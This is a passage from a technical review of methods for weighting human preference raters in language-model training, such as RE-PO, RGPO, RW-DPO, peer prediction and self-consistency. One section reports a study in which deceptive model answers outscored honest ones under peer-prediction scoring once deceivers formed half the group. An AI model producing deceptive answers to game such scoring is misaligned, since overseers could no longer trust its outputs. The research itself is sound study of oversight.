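Finally, each rater must label enough pairs for their reliability to be estimated precisely. In the RE-PO example, a reliability of 0.75 estimated from 100 pairs has a standard error of about 0.06, even if the model is right about every pair. If the model's probabilities were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the standard error would be 0.25, and the developer would need roughly 19 times as many labels for the same precision. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the EM algorithm often estimates error rates as exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by adding the equivalent of about eight earlier ratings with 60% accuracy for each possible true answer.

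Few preference datasets meet these requirements. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, so its 227 raters gave about 184 labels each on average. But some gave very few, and Huang and colleagues found that the reliability estimates for those raters were unstable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used the position of each label in the record as a stand-in. One "rater" may therefore combine the work of many people.

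### One weight for each comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid the need to identify raters. Their method, RW-DPO, published in October 2026, uses the same likelihood as Crowd-BT but gives each comparison its own weight $w_i$. The recorded label has probability

$$w_i\,p_i+(1-w_i)(1-p_i).$$

A weight of 1 means full trust, 0.5 means the label is ignored, and 0 means it is reversed. With so many free weights, the method could ignore or reverse any label that didn't fit, so it penalizes every weight below 1. It starts from an ordinary DPO model, and any label that the model agrees with or only mildly contradicts keeps a weight of exactly 1. The penalty stops growing below a chosen weight, so the weight of a strongly contradicted label can fall to 0.

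For example, suppose the model, after rescaling its score gaps, gives a label a probability of 0.1. The developer sets the method to start lowering weights at one standard deviation of contradiction and to stop increasing the penalty at a weight of 0.5. If the model stays fixed, the label's weight falls to 0.71, 0.52, 0.12 and then 0, when the method starts training on the opposite choice.

Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the true preference probabilities would often misjudge whether a label was reversed, because a single label contains little evidence. If correct and reversed labels are equally common, the error rate is 20% on a pair that divides careful raters 80 to 20. Finding every reversed label in a set of 10,000 would require score gaps of about 9.2, at which 99.99% of careful raters agree. The paper's proof that the method finds the detectable reversals also assumes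 a simple linear model and a first fit that points in the right direction.

Weighting each comparison has one clear advantage over weighting each rater, which is that the careful raters in the flattery example would keep full weight on the 80 ordinary pairs wherever the model's predictions did not strongly contradict their choices. But RW-DPO cannot take a rater's record into account when her choice differs from the model's prediction. If the model gives her choice a probability of 0.1, RE-PO's confidence in her label is 0.31 when her reliability is 0.80, and 0.84 when her reliability is 0.98. RW-DPO would give both labels the same weight.

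### Consensus weights and peer-prediction scores compared

Both approaches compare a rater's labels with other people's, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Consensus weight | Peer-prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give better labels more influence on training | Make careful, honest reporting pay |
| Standard | A preference inferred from all labels | Reports by one or more other raters |
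| Main assumptions | One true preference per pair, or one shared set of preference probabilities; independent errors; raters mostly better than chance | Signals that help predict other raters' signals; other raters report honestly; further conditions that vary by mechanism |
| Do her own labels shape the standard? | Yes | No |
| Is honesty an equilibrium? | Not in general | Yes, under the mechanism's assumptions |

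RGPO and RE-PO both judge a rater partly against her own labels. In RGPO, her label helps determine the preference she is judged by. On a MultiPref pair, it is one of four votes. In RE-PO, her labels help train the model she is judged against. If training passes over the data several times, a large model may memorize her choices, which raises her estimated reliability because the model's predictions then match her labels. A developer could prevent this by judging each rater with a model trained only on other people's labels, much as peer prediction scores her only against other people's reports.

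Cao et al. and Huang et al. treat reliability as a fixed trait and do not analyze what raters would do if their pay depended on it. In the RE-PO example, each additional agreement per 100 pairs raises a rater's final reliability by 0.0125, so a rater paid by reliability should report whichever response she expects the model to favor. If the responses look alike before she reads them and other raters are honest, her own judgment is her best clue to which one the model will favor, and she may well earn more by reporting it honestly. If she knows that the model favors long responses, she has a reason to hide a preference for a short one, the same reason the eBay buyer had for hiding a bad experience.

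Raters can also get top reliability scores when their agreement is uninformative. If all raters always pick the longer response, RE-PO's model learns to favor length and everyone's estimated reliability approaches 1. A rater who starts reading carefully will disagree with the model more often and receive less weight. Many peer-prediction mechanisms share this weakness.

### Why a sound payment can be a poor weight

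A score can make honesty every rater's best choice and still rank the raters wrongly. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score can do this because an honest rater's average depends on her peer's accuracy as well as her own. With shuffled responses, a rater who is right 80% of the time averages 0.06 if her peer is right 60% of the time, while a rater who is right only 60% of the time averages 0.09 if her peer is right 95% of the time. Both do best by being honest, so the score works for payment, but a developer who used it to weight raters would give the less accurate one more weight.

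Miller and colleagues' budget-balanced payments subtract another rater's score, so they also depend partly on how well someone else did. If all raters are honest and equally accurate, their totals average zero regardless of their accuracy, which makes the totals useless as training weights.

Payments can also vary with what honest raters report. In Miller and colleagues' product example, with scores shifted so that none is negative, honest raters score an average of 0.64 after a good experience and 0.55 after a bad one. If the developer weighted each report by its score, and every report was honest, bad experiences would make up 35% of the reports but about 32% of the total weight.

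Averaging over many randomly chosen peers removes much of the random variation from Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method for the two-answer case also removes the effect of the peers' accuracy. With shuffled responses, Ann's average score is 0.24 with Bea and 0.16 with Cat, and Bea and Cat's score with each other is 0.12. Multiplying Ann's two scores, dividing by twice the third score and taking the square root gives 0.40, the amount by which Ann's accuracy exceeds one half. The same agreement data can therefore determine both a rater's payment and her weight, but the weight is correct only if the three raters' errors are independent.

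## Experiments on whether the weights find better raters and train better models

Student grades, forecasts and medical diagnoses can often be checked against correct answers, so researchers can compute scores from people's reports alone and then see whether the high scorers were more accurate. Preference data rarely come with correct answers, so researchers test the weights less directly, by training a language model with and without them and comparing the responses.

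### Grading the graders

In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) examined whether peer-prediction scores measure how accurately students grade one another's work, a property they call measurement integrity. A scoring method can reward honest grading and still lack this property, because students' incentives depend on the average score they expect, while a fair grade depends on the score they actually get.

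Burrell and Schoenebeck began with simulated classes of 500 students and up to 15 assignments. Each submission had a true grade from 0 to 10, and four students graded it. The simulated students reported honestly but differed in bias and effort. The simplest score, a consensus score, penalized a student by the squared difference between her grade and the average of all four grades, including her own. They compared it with a bonus for agreement and with several peer-prediction scores, including a version of correlated agreement.

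The consensus score tracked true accuracy best, and with enough assignments the correlation was almost perfect. Most of the peer-prediction scores did worse than even the bonus for agreement, although the researchers averaged each score over all possible peers to reduce luck. Kong's determinant score gave every student zero unless the researchers changed the set-up. With eleven possible grades, it requires two students to have graded at least 22 of the same submissions, and each student graded only four per assignment.

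Two peer-prediction scores did better than the rest. Both used a statistical model of each student's bias and reliability to estimate how strongly two students' grades should be related. Without such a model, the researchers had too little data to estimate this for each pair and had to use one estimate for the whole class. One of the two ranked students well but occasionally gave someone an extremely low score. A developer could use it to rank raters, but it would make a poor weight because weights depend on the size of the score.

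Burrell and Schoenebeck repeated the comparison with 10,857 grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The results were noisier, but the same scores performed best. The top two were the consensus score and a version of it that corrects for bias. The bonus for agreement and the two model-based peer-prediction scores followed, too close together to rank. The model-based scores did especially well early in the semester, when there was little data.

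The test on real grades probably favored the consensus scores, because instructors set only some of the "true" grades and others came from an algorithm that used the students' own grades. The simulation did not have this problem and produced a similar ranking. In both tests, the consensus scores were among the easiest to game.

### Finding good forecasters and diagnosticians

Peer-prediction scores did better when they were used only to pick out a small group of good forecasters. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used 14 datasets of people's forecasts and scored each person without using the outcomes. For each question, they combined the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of forecasters or the top ten, whichever was more.

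They tried five peer-prediction scores, including correlated agreement and Kong's determinant score. Each of the five produced combined forecasts that were significantly more accurate than those of four existing methods that also work without track records. The differences among the five scores were not statistically significant.

One of the four existing methods was a statistical model in the tradition of Dawid and Skene, which makes this a rare comparison of peer-prediction scores with consensus estimates on the same data. It does not show which approach measures people better, because the peer-prediction scores were used to select a few forecasters, while the statistical model used everyone's forecasts. A fairer test would also use the model's estimates to select the top tenth of forecasters.

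Even simple agreement with others can identify accurate people. Kurvers, Argenziano and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, measured how often each person's yes-or-no decisions matched other people's. Those who matched others more often were also more accurate at diagnosing breast and skin cancer, forecasting geopolitical events and answering general knowledge questions.

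If errors are independent, the agreement formula in the last section implies that more accurate people agree with their peers more often only when those peers are right more than half the time. When peers are right 70% of the time, someone who is right 90% of the time agrees with them 66% of the time, and someone who is right 60% of the time agrees with them 54% of the time. If a misleading question lowers the peers' accuracy to 40%, the first person agrees with them 42% of the time and the second 48%, so the less accurate person looks better. The same happens on pairs where a flattering response fools most raters.

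### How much good weights could add

Weights can help only if raters differ in quality. In the first section's model, rater $k$ reads carefully with probability $\eta_k$ and otherwise flips a coin. On pairs that divide careful raters almost evenly, the best weight is proportional to $\eta_k$. Using these weights is as good as multiplying the number of labels by

$$\frac{\text{average of }\eta_k^2}{(\text{average of }\eta_k)^2}.$$

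If every rater flips a coin on one pair in five, the ratio is 1 and weighting raters doesn't help. If four raters in five always read carefully and the fifth always flips a coin, the overall share of coin flips is the same but the ratio is $0.8/0.64=1.25$, so perfect weights would help as much as collecting 25% more labels. If half of the raters always read carefully and the other half do so 60% of the time, perfect weights would help only as much as collecting 6% more labels. Estimated weights will help less than perfect weights in both of these cases.

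A simulation by Beskorovainyi had a similar result. When no simulated labeler did worse than chance and three labeled each item, majority vote and a simple agreement weight both recovered 85.4% of the correct labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7%. Its lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 percentage points when the simulation included two adversarial labelers and labelers missed true matches more often than they accepted false ones. The method can learn such patterns because it estimates a separate error rate for each answer. If a developer shuffles the responses, raters have little reason to make more errors in one direction than the other, so the method would lose much of this extra advantage.

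*STABLEVAL* also found that the advantage of Dawid and Skene's method over majority vote grew with the share of adversarial raters. But the method ranked AI systems less accurately when just 10% of the raters were unusually strict.

### Language models that score one another

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* tested a peer-prediction score on language models' written answers to 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely another model is to give a particular answer. It does this once without seeing the answer under evaluation, $A_s$, and once after seeing it. If the other model's answer is $A_t$, the score is

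$$\log\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t).$$

An answer scores well if it makes other models' answers easier to predict. The researchers used the correct answers only to check the results. The table shows how closely three kinds of scores correlated with whether an answer was correct.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency-based score | Direct rating by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
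| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did best with small experts, and with the two largest it favored wrong answers. The paper attributes the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but this explains only a small part of the problem. If scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, with half of the answers right, the correlation would still be about 0.80. The comparison also cannot make a positive correlation negative.

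The paper suggests that large experts do worse because they can predict other models' answers without help, so an honest answer adds little. That could explain a correlation near zero, but not one of −0.16.

Averaging over whole subjects raised the correlation to 0.50 overall, with 0.66 in science, technology and mathematics and 0.33 in other subjects. It was 0.80 in mathematics alone, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Each data point is one model's average in one subject, so these figures partly reflect how hard the subjects are. Preference labels often concern writing and judgment, where the scores did much worse than in mathematics.

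With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. Honest answers usually still scored higher with a 360-million-parameter expert.

The researchers also used the scores for training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, preferring the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's direct ratings. Three of the four participants in this experiment were honest, so the scoring could rely on an honest majority.

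*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a determinant-based score, like Kong's, to reward several language models for judging another model's answers honestly. Factual accuracy improved significantly on several benchmarks without fine-tuning. These two studies are good evidence that peer-prediction scores can improve a model's answers to factual questions, but neither tested the scores on people's preference labels.

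### RE-PO on preference data

Cao and colleagues trained two open models on MultiPref, once with ordinary DPO and once with RE-PO, which estimated the reliability of each of the 227 raters. They compared the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges whether a model's response to each of 805 prompts is better than a reference response. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer responses.

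| Trained model | Judge | DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Standard | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 30.2% | 32.9% |

With 805 prompts, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of up to 1.7 percentage points, so the 4.4-point gain for Llama is probably not just luck in the choice of prompts. It is harder to tell how much of the gain could be luck in training, because Cao and colleagues report one result for each setting.

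Cao and colleagues get their main results from the datasets without rater identities, where RE-PO uses a single average reliability for all labels. They argue that this average can stand in for the reliabilities of a whole group. A reward model called ArmoRM, not people, chose the preferred responses in the Llama dataset.

RE-PO nevertheless beat the standard version of all four training methods on both models, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points in length-controlled win rate. These gains must come from how it treats individual labels that contradict the model. In most cases, RE-PO also beat label smoothing, a simpler method that treats every label as slightly uncertain. Label smoothing did better with one training method on Mistral (28.5% versus 27.6%) and with another on Llama (48.1% versus 46.9%).

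The largest gain also depended on the settings. With DPO on Mistral, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% under Cao and colleagues' usual starting reliability and update rate. The result was between 30.9% and 31.4% with other starting reliabilities, and between 30.1% and 33.4% with other update rates. At two of these update rates, the raw win rate, which does not correct for length, was lower than with ordinary DPO. Cao and colleagues used the best settings for their main results, so the 7.0-point gain is probably larger than a developer should expect.

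### Did RE-PO find the careless raters?

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO's reliability estimates on copies of UltraFeedback with different amounts of artificial noise, using GPT-4o's labels as the correct answers. In one version, RE-PO estimated the reliability of a single simulated rater. In another, one rater's labels had no added noise and a second rater's labels became steadily noisier. The estimates stayed close to the reliabilities calculated from GPT-4o's labels, even though the trained model had only 0.5 billion parameters.

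This shows that RE-PO can measure the kind of error it assumes. The test was favorable because the added errors were random, so they did not cluster on difficult pairs, and the simulated raters did not share a preference for flattery or length beyond what was already in the original labels. Each simulated rater also labeled a full copy of the dataset, while the average MultiPref rater labeled about 184 pairs.

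On MultiPref, RE-PO estimated that most raters were highly reliable and a smaller group much less so. The pattern was similar for starting reliabilities from 0.80 to 0.99, so the labels must have influenced the estimates. But a rater with unusual tastes would get a low estimate just as a careless one would.

MultiPref's raters include domain experts, but Cao and colleagues do not report whether the experts got higher reliability estimates, even on factual questions. Huang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of the same 227 raters, but neither paper compares its ranking with the other's.

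Individual examples show that RE-PO can find labels that look wrong. One prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The rejected response gave the right number and a short explanation. The preferred response gave the same number, then invented and answered a series of further questions. RE-PO's confidence in this label was 0.037. The example comes from one of the datasets without rater identities, so it doesn't show whether RE-PO can identify bad raters.

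### RGPO and the pairs it dropped

Huang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref. RGPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 35.6% to 38.3%. They also evaluated the models on Arena-Hard, where a language model again judges the responses, this time to 500 difficult prompts. They then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered.

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
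|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal votes | 35.6% | 39.5% | 43.7% |
| DPO without labels that raters were unsure of | 36.1% | 38.7% | 45.2% |
| Weighting pairs by agreement only | 35.8% | 39.0% | 42.5% |
| Estimating reliability only | 37.5% | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 40.7% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from estimating reliability, which can reverse a pair's preferred response or drop the pair as a tie. With equal votes, 12% of the pairs in MultiPref were ties. RGPO raised this to 29%, which left 7,424 pairs for training instead of 9,177. On HelpSteer2, the share of ties rose from 12% to 32%.

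Dropping difficult pairs might improve the model even if the reliability estimates were worthless. Huang and colleagues removed labels that raters had marked as uncertain or as guesses. This affected only 1,712 of 41,844 labels (4%), while RGPO dropped 19% of the pairs that equal votes would have kept. Even this small change produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. They could have tested the effect of dropping difficult pairs more directly by using equal votes and dropping as many pairs as RGPO did, starting with those on which raters disagreed most.

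The shorter training time has the same cause. Huang and colleagues credit RGPO with making training more efficient because each pass over the data took about 19% less time, but the number of pairs fell by almost exactly the same percentage.

### Did weighting pairs by agreement help?

The evidence for RGPO's second step, which weights pairs by how much their raters agree, is weaker. Huang and colleagues tried using their measure of agreement directly as the weight. With this weighting, a pair on which four equally reliable raters split three to one counts 19% as much as a unanimous pair. The win rate was 35.5%, no better than with ordinary DPO and two percentage points lower than when they estimated rater reliability but did not weight pairs.

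The version they adopted compresses the weights. The table shows how the results changed with the constant $\lambda$ in its formula.

| $\lambda$ | Range of weights | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50–0.98 | 36.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.50–0.88 | 38.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.50–0.79 | 37.7% |
| 2.0 | 0.50–0.73 | 36.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.50–0.69 | 36.4% |
| 3.0 | 0.50–0.66 | 39.1% |

The best result came from the setting that treated pairs most equally. Raising $\lambda$ from 2.5 to 3.0 hardly changes the weights, yet the win rate rose by 2.7 percentage points, about as much as RGPO's whole gain over DPO. Some of this variation is probably chance. Huang and colleagues list a single random seed for training, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

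The results are more persuasive together than individually. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with three standard training methods on two models, two datasets and three benchmark measures. RGPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. Ten of those 15 were for SimPO, a training method that was unstable on HelpSteer2. The four declines were small. The largest was from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard, for DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The comparisons overlap, because each trained model appears in three of them, but improvement in 32 of 36 is unlikely to be pure luck.

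### HelpSteer2 and its stand-in raters

On HelpSteer2, part of RGPO's apparent benefit was that the win rate fell less with it than without it. Before preference training, Llama-3-8B had a raw win rate of 31.6%. SimPO lowered it to 12.3% alone and 25.6% with RGPO, while DPO lowered it to 29.0% alone and 29.4% with RGPO. When training makes a model worse, using fewer pairs and smaller weights may help simply because the model changes less.

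These results also provide little evidence about finding better raters, because the raters here are only positions in the record. RGPO's reliability estimates for the six positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Huang and colleagues take this range, together with differences in how the positions score responses, as evidence that the positions reflect real differences in labeling. For example, scores in the first three positions were higher on average, and those in the last position differed least between the two responses.

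Such differences could also come from how NVIDIA collected or sorted the labels. If it had asked for extra labels only on disputed pairs, the later positions would show less agreement whoever the raters were. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in identities may add noise to their estimates.

Neither the gains on HelpSteer2 nor RE-PO's main results required knowing who gave which label. To test whether rater identities add anything, a developer could run RE-PO on MultiPref twice, once with all 227 identities and once with every label assigned to one rater. Cao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

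### What a language model's verdict can show

Both papers use language models to judge the trained models' responses. A higher win rate means that the judge chose those responses more often, but careful people may not prefer them. Consensus weighting gives more influence to majority tastes. If most raters and the judge both favor a confident tone or neat lists, the weighting can raise the win rate by making the model use them more. The length-controlled win rate corrects only for the judge's bias toward longer responses.

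Cao and colleagues' second judge makes it less likely that their gains depend on the quirks of one model, but the gains could still depend on biases that many language models share. Neither paper had people compare the trained models' responses, so neither shows whether the raters who received less weight would have liked them.

Both papers also train the language model without a separate reward model. The final win rate then depends on the labels, but also on the training method, the number of steps and how far the model is allowed to drift from its starting point. RGPO's results with SimPO show how large these other effects can be.

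A developer could test the weights more directly by training one reward model with them and another without, then checking which more often predicts the choices of people whose labels were in neither model's training data. Nobody appears to have published such a test of RE-PO, RGPO or a peer-prediction score.

The test would need a fairly large set of new labels. Suppose the two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs, and one is one percentage point more accurate. With $n$ test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.10/n}$, so it takes about 4,000 pairs, almost two-fifths of the number in MultiPref, for the difference to reach two standard errors.

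No one appears to have compared a peer-prediction score with a consensus weight on the same preference data. MultiPref would allow this comparison, because it identifies its raters and has four labels per pair. A developer could compute both scores for each rater from half of the pairs, then test which score better predicts how often the rater agrees with domain experts on factual questions in the other half.

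## Disagreement from error, from different preferences and from no preference

A rater can receive a low consensus weight for three reasons. She may be careless. She may read carefully but have a stable preference that most other raters don't share. Or she may have no settled preference, so that her choice depends on what she happens to notice that day. A developer has good reason to discount careless labels, but may need to know about a stable minority preference. When a rater has no settled preference, clarifying the question may help more than lowering her weight.

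How often a rater agrees with the consensus does not show whether her disagreements come from error, different preferences or no preference. Suppose RE-PO's model gives its preferred response a probability of 0.9 on every pair, and a typical careful rater picks that response 90% of the time. One rater is in a hurry and flips a coin on 60% of pairs, so she agrees with the model on $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.5=66\%$. A second rater reads every pair but likes short answers, which reverses her preference on 30% of pairs, so she agrees with the model on $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=66\%$. A third rater also reads every pair but has no settled view on 60% of them, where she is equally likely to pick either response, so she too agrees with the model on 66%. RE-PO estimates a reliability of 0.70 for all three.

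The second rater disagrees mostly on pairs where length matters, while the hurried rater could disagree on any pair. A single reliability number for each rater does not show this difference.

### A careful rater whose labels count in reverse

Cao and colleagues assume that each pair has one noise-free preference, the label it would get if nobody made errors. Under this assumption, a rater with different tastes looks like a rater who makes many mistakes.

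The effect is most severe for a rater who disagrees with the majority on most pairs. Suppose a careful rater belongs to a minority that prefers the opposite response on 62.5% of pairs, and she follows her group's taste 90% of the time. She then picks the model's preferred response on $0.375\times0.9+0.625\times0.1=40\%$ of pairs. A rater with reliability $\rho$ would pick it with probability $0.9\rho+0.1(1-\rho)$, which equals 0.40 when $\rho=0.375$. If her estimated reliability starts at 0.90 and the model stays fixed, successive rounds lower it to 0.70, 0.50, 0.42 and 0.39, and it settles at 0.375, the share of pairs on which the two groups have the same taste.

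A reliability below one half reverses the effect of her labels. When she rejects the model's preferred response, RE-PO's confidence in her label is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.375}{0.1\times0.375+0.9\times0.625}=0.06.$$

The training loss then puts a weight of 0.06 on her choice and 0.94 on the response she rejected. The model already gave the rejected response a probability of 0.90, so her label pushes that probability up toward 0.94 and lowers the probability of the response she picked. Her label also counts against her choice when she picks the model's preferred response, because the confidence in her label is then 0.84, which pulls that response's probability down from 0.90 toward 0.84.

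A rater who flips a coin on every pair would get a reliability of 0.5, and her labels would have no effect. RE-PO therefore ranks the careful rater with minority preferences below one who labels at random.

If the minority makes up a fifth of the raters, the majority's response gets 74% of the labels on pairs where the groups disagree, and ordinary training would give that response a probability of 0.74. With reliabilities of 1.00 for the majority and 0.375 for the minority, RE-PO's likelihood is highest when that probability is about 0.91. The majority's labels alone would give 0.90, so including the minority's labels moves the result slightly further from the minority's preference.

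Reversing labels makes sense for a rater who misread the instructions and has been marking the worse response. A developer could avoid reversing other raters' labels by keeping reliabilities from falling below one half, but the minority's labels would then have no effect.

### Comparing a rater with herself

Liu and colleagues propose judging raters by self-consistency instead, using pairs that each rater labels twice. Each rater's labels are compared only with her own, so she isn't penalized for having unusual taste.

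They compare this check with the usual one, agreement with an expert, using the first section's model of a rater who reads a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Her labels match the expert's with probability

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2},$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the preferences of careful raters and the expert point the same way. On a single pair it equals $4(p-\frac12)(p_e-\frac12)$, where $p$ and $p_e$ are the probabilities that a careful rater and the expert prefer the first response. The developer averages this over all pairs. The rater's two labels match each other with probability

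$$\frac{1+\eta(1-\delta)}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that, despite reading carefully, she answers the second time as if at random.

If $c=0.3$ and $\delta=0.1$, a rater who cuts her care from 100% to 80% lowers her agreement with the expert from 0.65 to 0.62 and her agreement with herself from 0.95 to 0.86. To catch 95% of raters who take 80% care while wrongly flagging only 5% of those who take full care, the developer needs about 2,800 expert labels per rater but only about 110 repeated pairs, by the usual approximation.

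The 100 to 500 checked labels mentioned in the first section are a lower limit, because a real inspector would not know the true preference probabilities. This range applies to PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, in which many pairs are close. An inspector would need far fewer labels on Skywork's data, where most pairs have a clear favorite. Liu and colleagues also show that self-consistency allows more precise estimates of care when $1-\delta$ is larger than $c$. They calculated the error rate of self-consistency for several assumed values of $\delta$ and found that it was below the lower limit for expert inspection over a wide range of sample sizes.

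This advantage depends on raters giving stable answers when they read carefully. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small test in which people picked the same side again after three days in 68% of cases. If they all read carefully both times, $\delta$ was 0.64. At that $\delta$, a rater who cut her care to 80% would match herself 64.4% of the time instead of 68%. Her agreement with an expert would fall by the same amount, from 68% to 64.4%, on pairs that divide careful people 80 to 20, so repeating pairs would be no better than asking the expert.

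The formula also leaves out carelessness on the second reading. If the rater can be careless on each reading independently, $\eta^2$ replaces $\eta$, and the rater who is careful 80% of the time agrees with herself 79% of the time instead of 86%. A developer who used the original formula would estimate that she is careful 64% of the time.

A more basic limitation is that repeated labels identify only the product $\eta(1-\delta)$. The hurried rater from the start of this section has $\eta=0.4$ and $\delta=0$, while the undecided rater has $\eta=1$ and $\delta=0.6$. Both repeat their own label 70% of the time. The rater who likes short answers always repeats hers if her taste is stable. Self-consistency can therefore be used to distinguish her from the other two, but not to distinguish the hurried rater from the undecided one.

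A developer could tell careful raters from those who click at random by repeating pairs on which the rater first called one response much better. A careful rater should nearly always choose the same response again, even if she wavers on close pairs, while a rater who clicked "much better" at random will often choose the other response.

### Paying for self-consistency

Liu and colleagues also ask how well a company can do by paying raters for self-consistency. In their model, the company announces a payment rule and the rater chooses how much care to take, weighing the expected pay against the effort. She dislikes risk, so a company that pays according to a noisy score must pay her more on average. They compare this company with one that can observe her care directly.

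If pay rises steadily with the number of matches, the company's shortfall from this benchmark shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of repeated pairs. They prove that no payment rule can improve on this rate. If the rater instead gets a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. Going from 100 to 400 repeated pairs would cut the first shortfall by 75% and the second by about 56%. If the rater doesn't mind risk, the noise costs the company nothing, and steadily rising pay reaches the benchmark however few pairs the company repeats.

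Better monitoring also reduces the shortfall more under steadily rising pay than under a threshold bonus. With $c=0.3$, $\delta=0.1$ and care of 80%, one repeated pair carries almost 18 times as much information about care as one expert label, by the measure they use. Replacing expert labels with the same number of repeated pairs would cut the shortfall to about one-eighteenth under steadily rising pay and to about a quarter under a threshold bonus. This assumes that a rater can raise her self-consistency only by taking more care, but some raters may find ways to fake consistency.

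### Answers without a preference behind them

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Philip Converse's 1964 study, in which the same people gave only weakly related answers to the same political questions at different times. They sort the ratings in preference data into four types:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference.
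- A *constructed preference* is one a person puts together on the spot, from whichever considerations come to mind.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a problem with the task, such as a rater who misreads the scale.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the person values, even if she has not fully made up her mind.

They looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same response from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One constructed preference concerned a noncommittal answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored at 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed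 a different side each time. In one artifact, a person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected only conflicting scores. They also considered the type of content when classifying each case, which partly explains why they labeled all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

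Their broader rates of inconsistency are hard to interpret. For PRISM, they report 19.9% in one place and 54.9% in another, both for pairs of similar items whose scores differ by at least 15 points. They matched items by prompt, so some of these pairs contain different responses, which a consistent rater may well score differently. Of 135 conflicts over identical prompts, only 44 involved the same response from the same model.

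*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. Its 100 raters scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and 673 cases in which a rater had scored both prompts in a pair. In 240 of these cases (35.7%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. But Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In 106 of the 240 cases, the rater had scored that more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which Ghafouri and colleagues elsewhere count as consistent.

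The three pairs that they judged equivalent are better evidence. On these, 16.7% of raters scored the two items in a pair more than 30 points apart. The share was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24.2% for two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the first reactor request at 100 and the second at 0, although the two requests differed mainly in technical vocabulary.

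Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains such swings, because everyone in the data had passed attention checks. Those checks rule out people who ignored the task altogether, but a person can pass an easy check and still skim a technical prompt. The evidence comes from numerical scores, and a rater whose scores change by 15 points may still choose the same response whenever one is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences in such cases.

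### The raters that filtering removed

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm flipped. Less consistent raters also tended to be more permissive. Inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with average harm score, and the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half.

Because PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, they measured inconsistency by sorting the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculating how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in an equal number of her scores drawn at random from all themes. A ratio near 0 means that she scores prompts on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means that knowing the theme barely helps predict her score.

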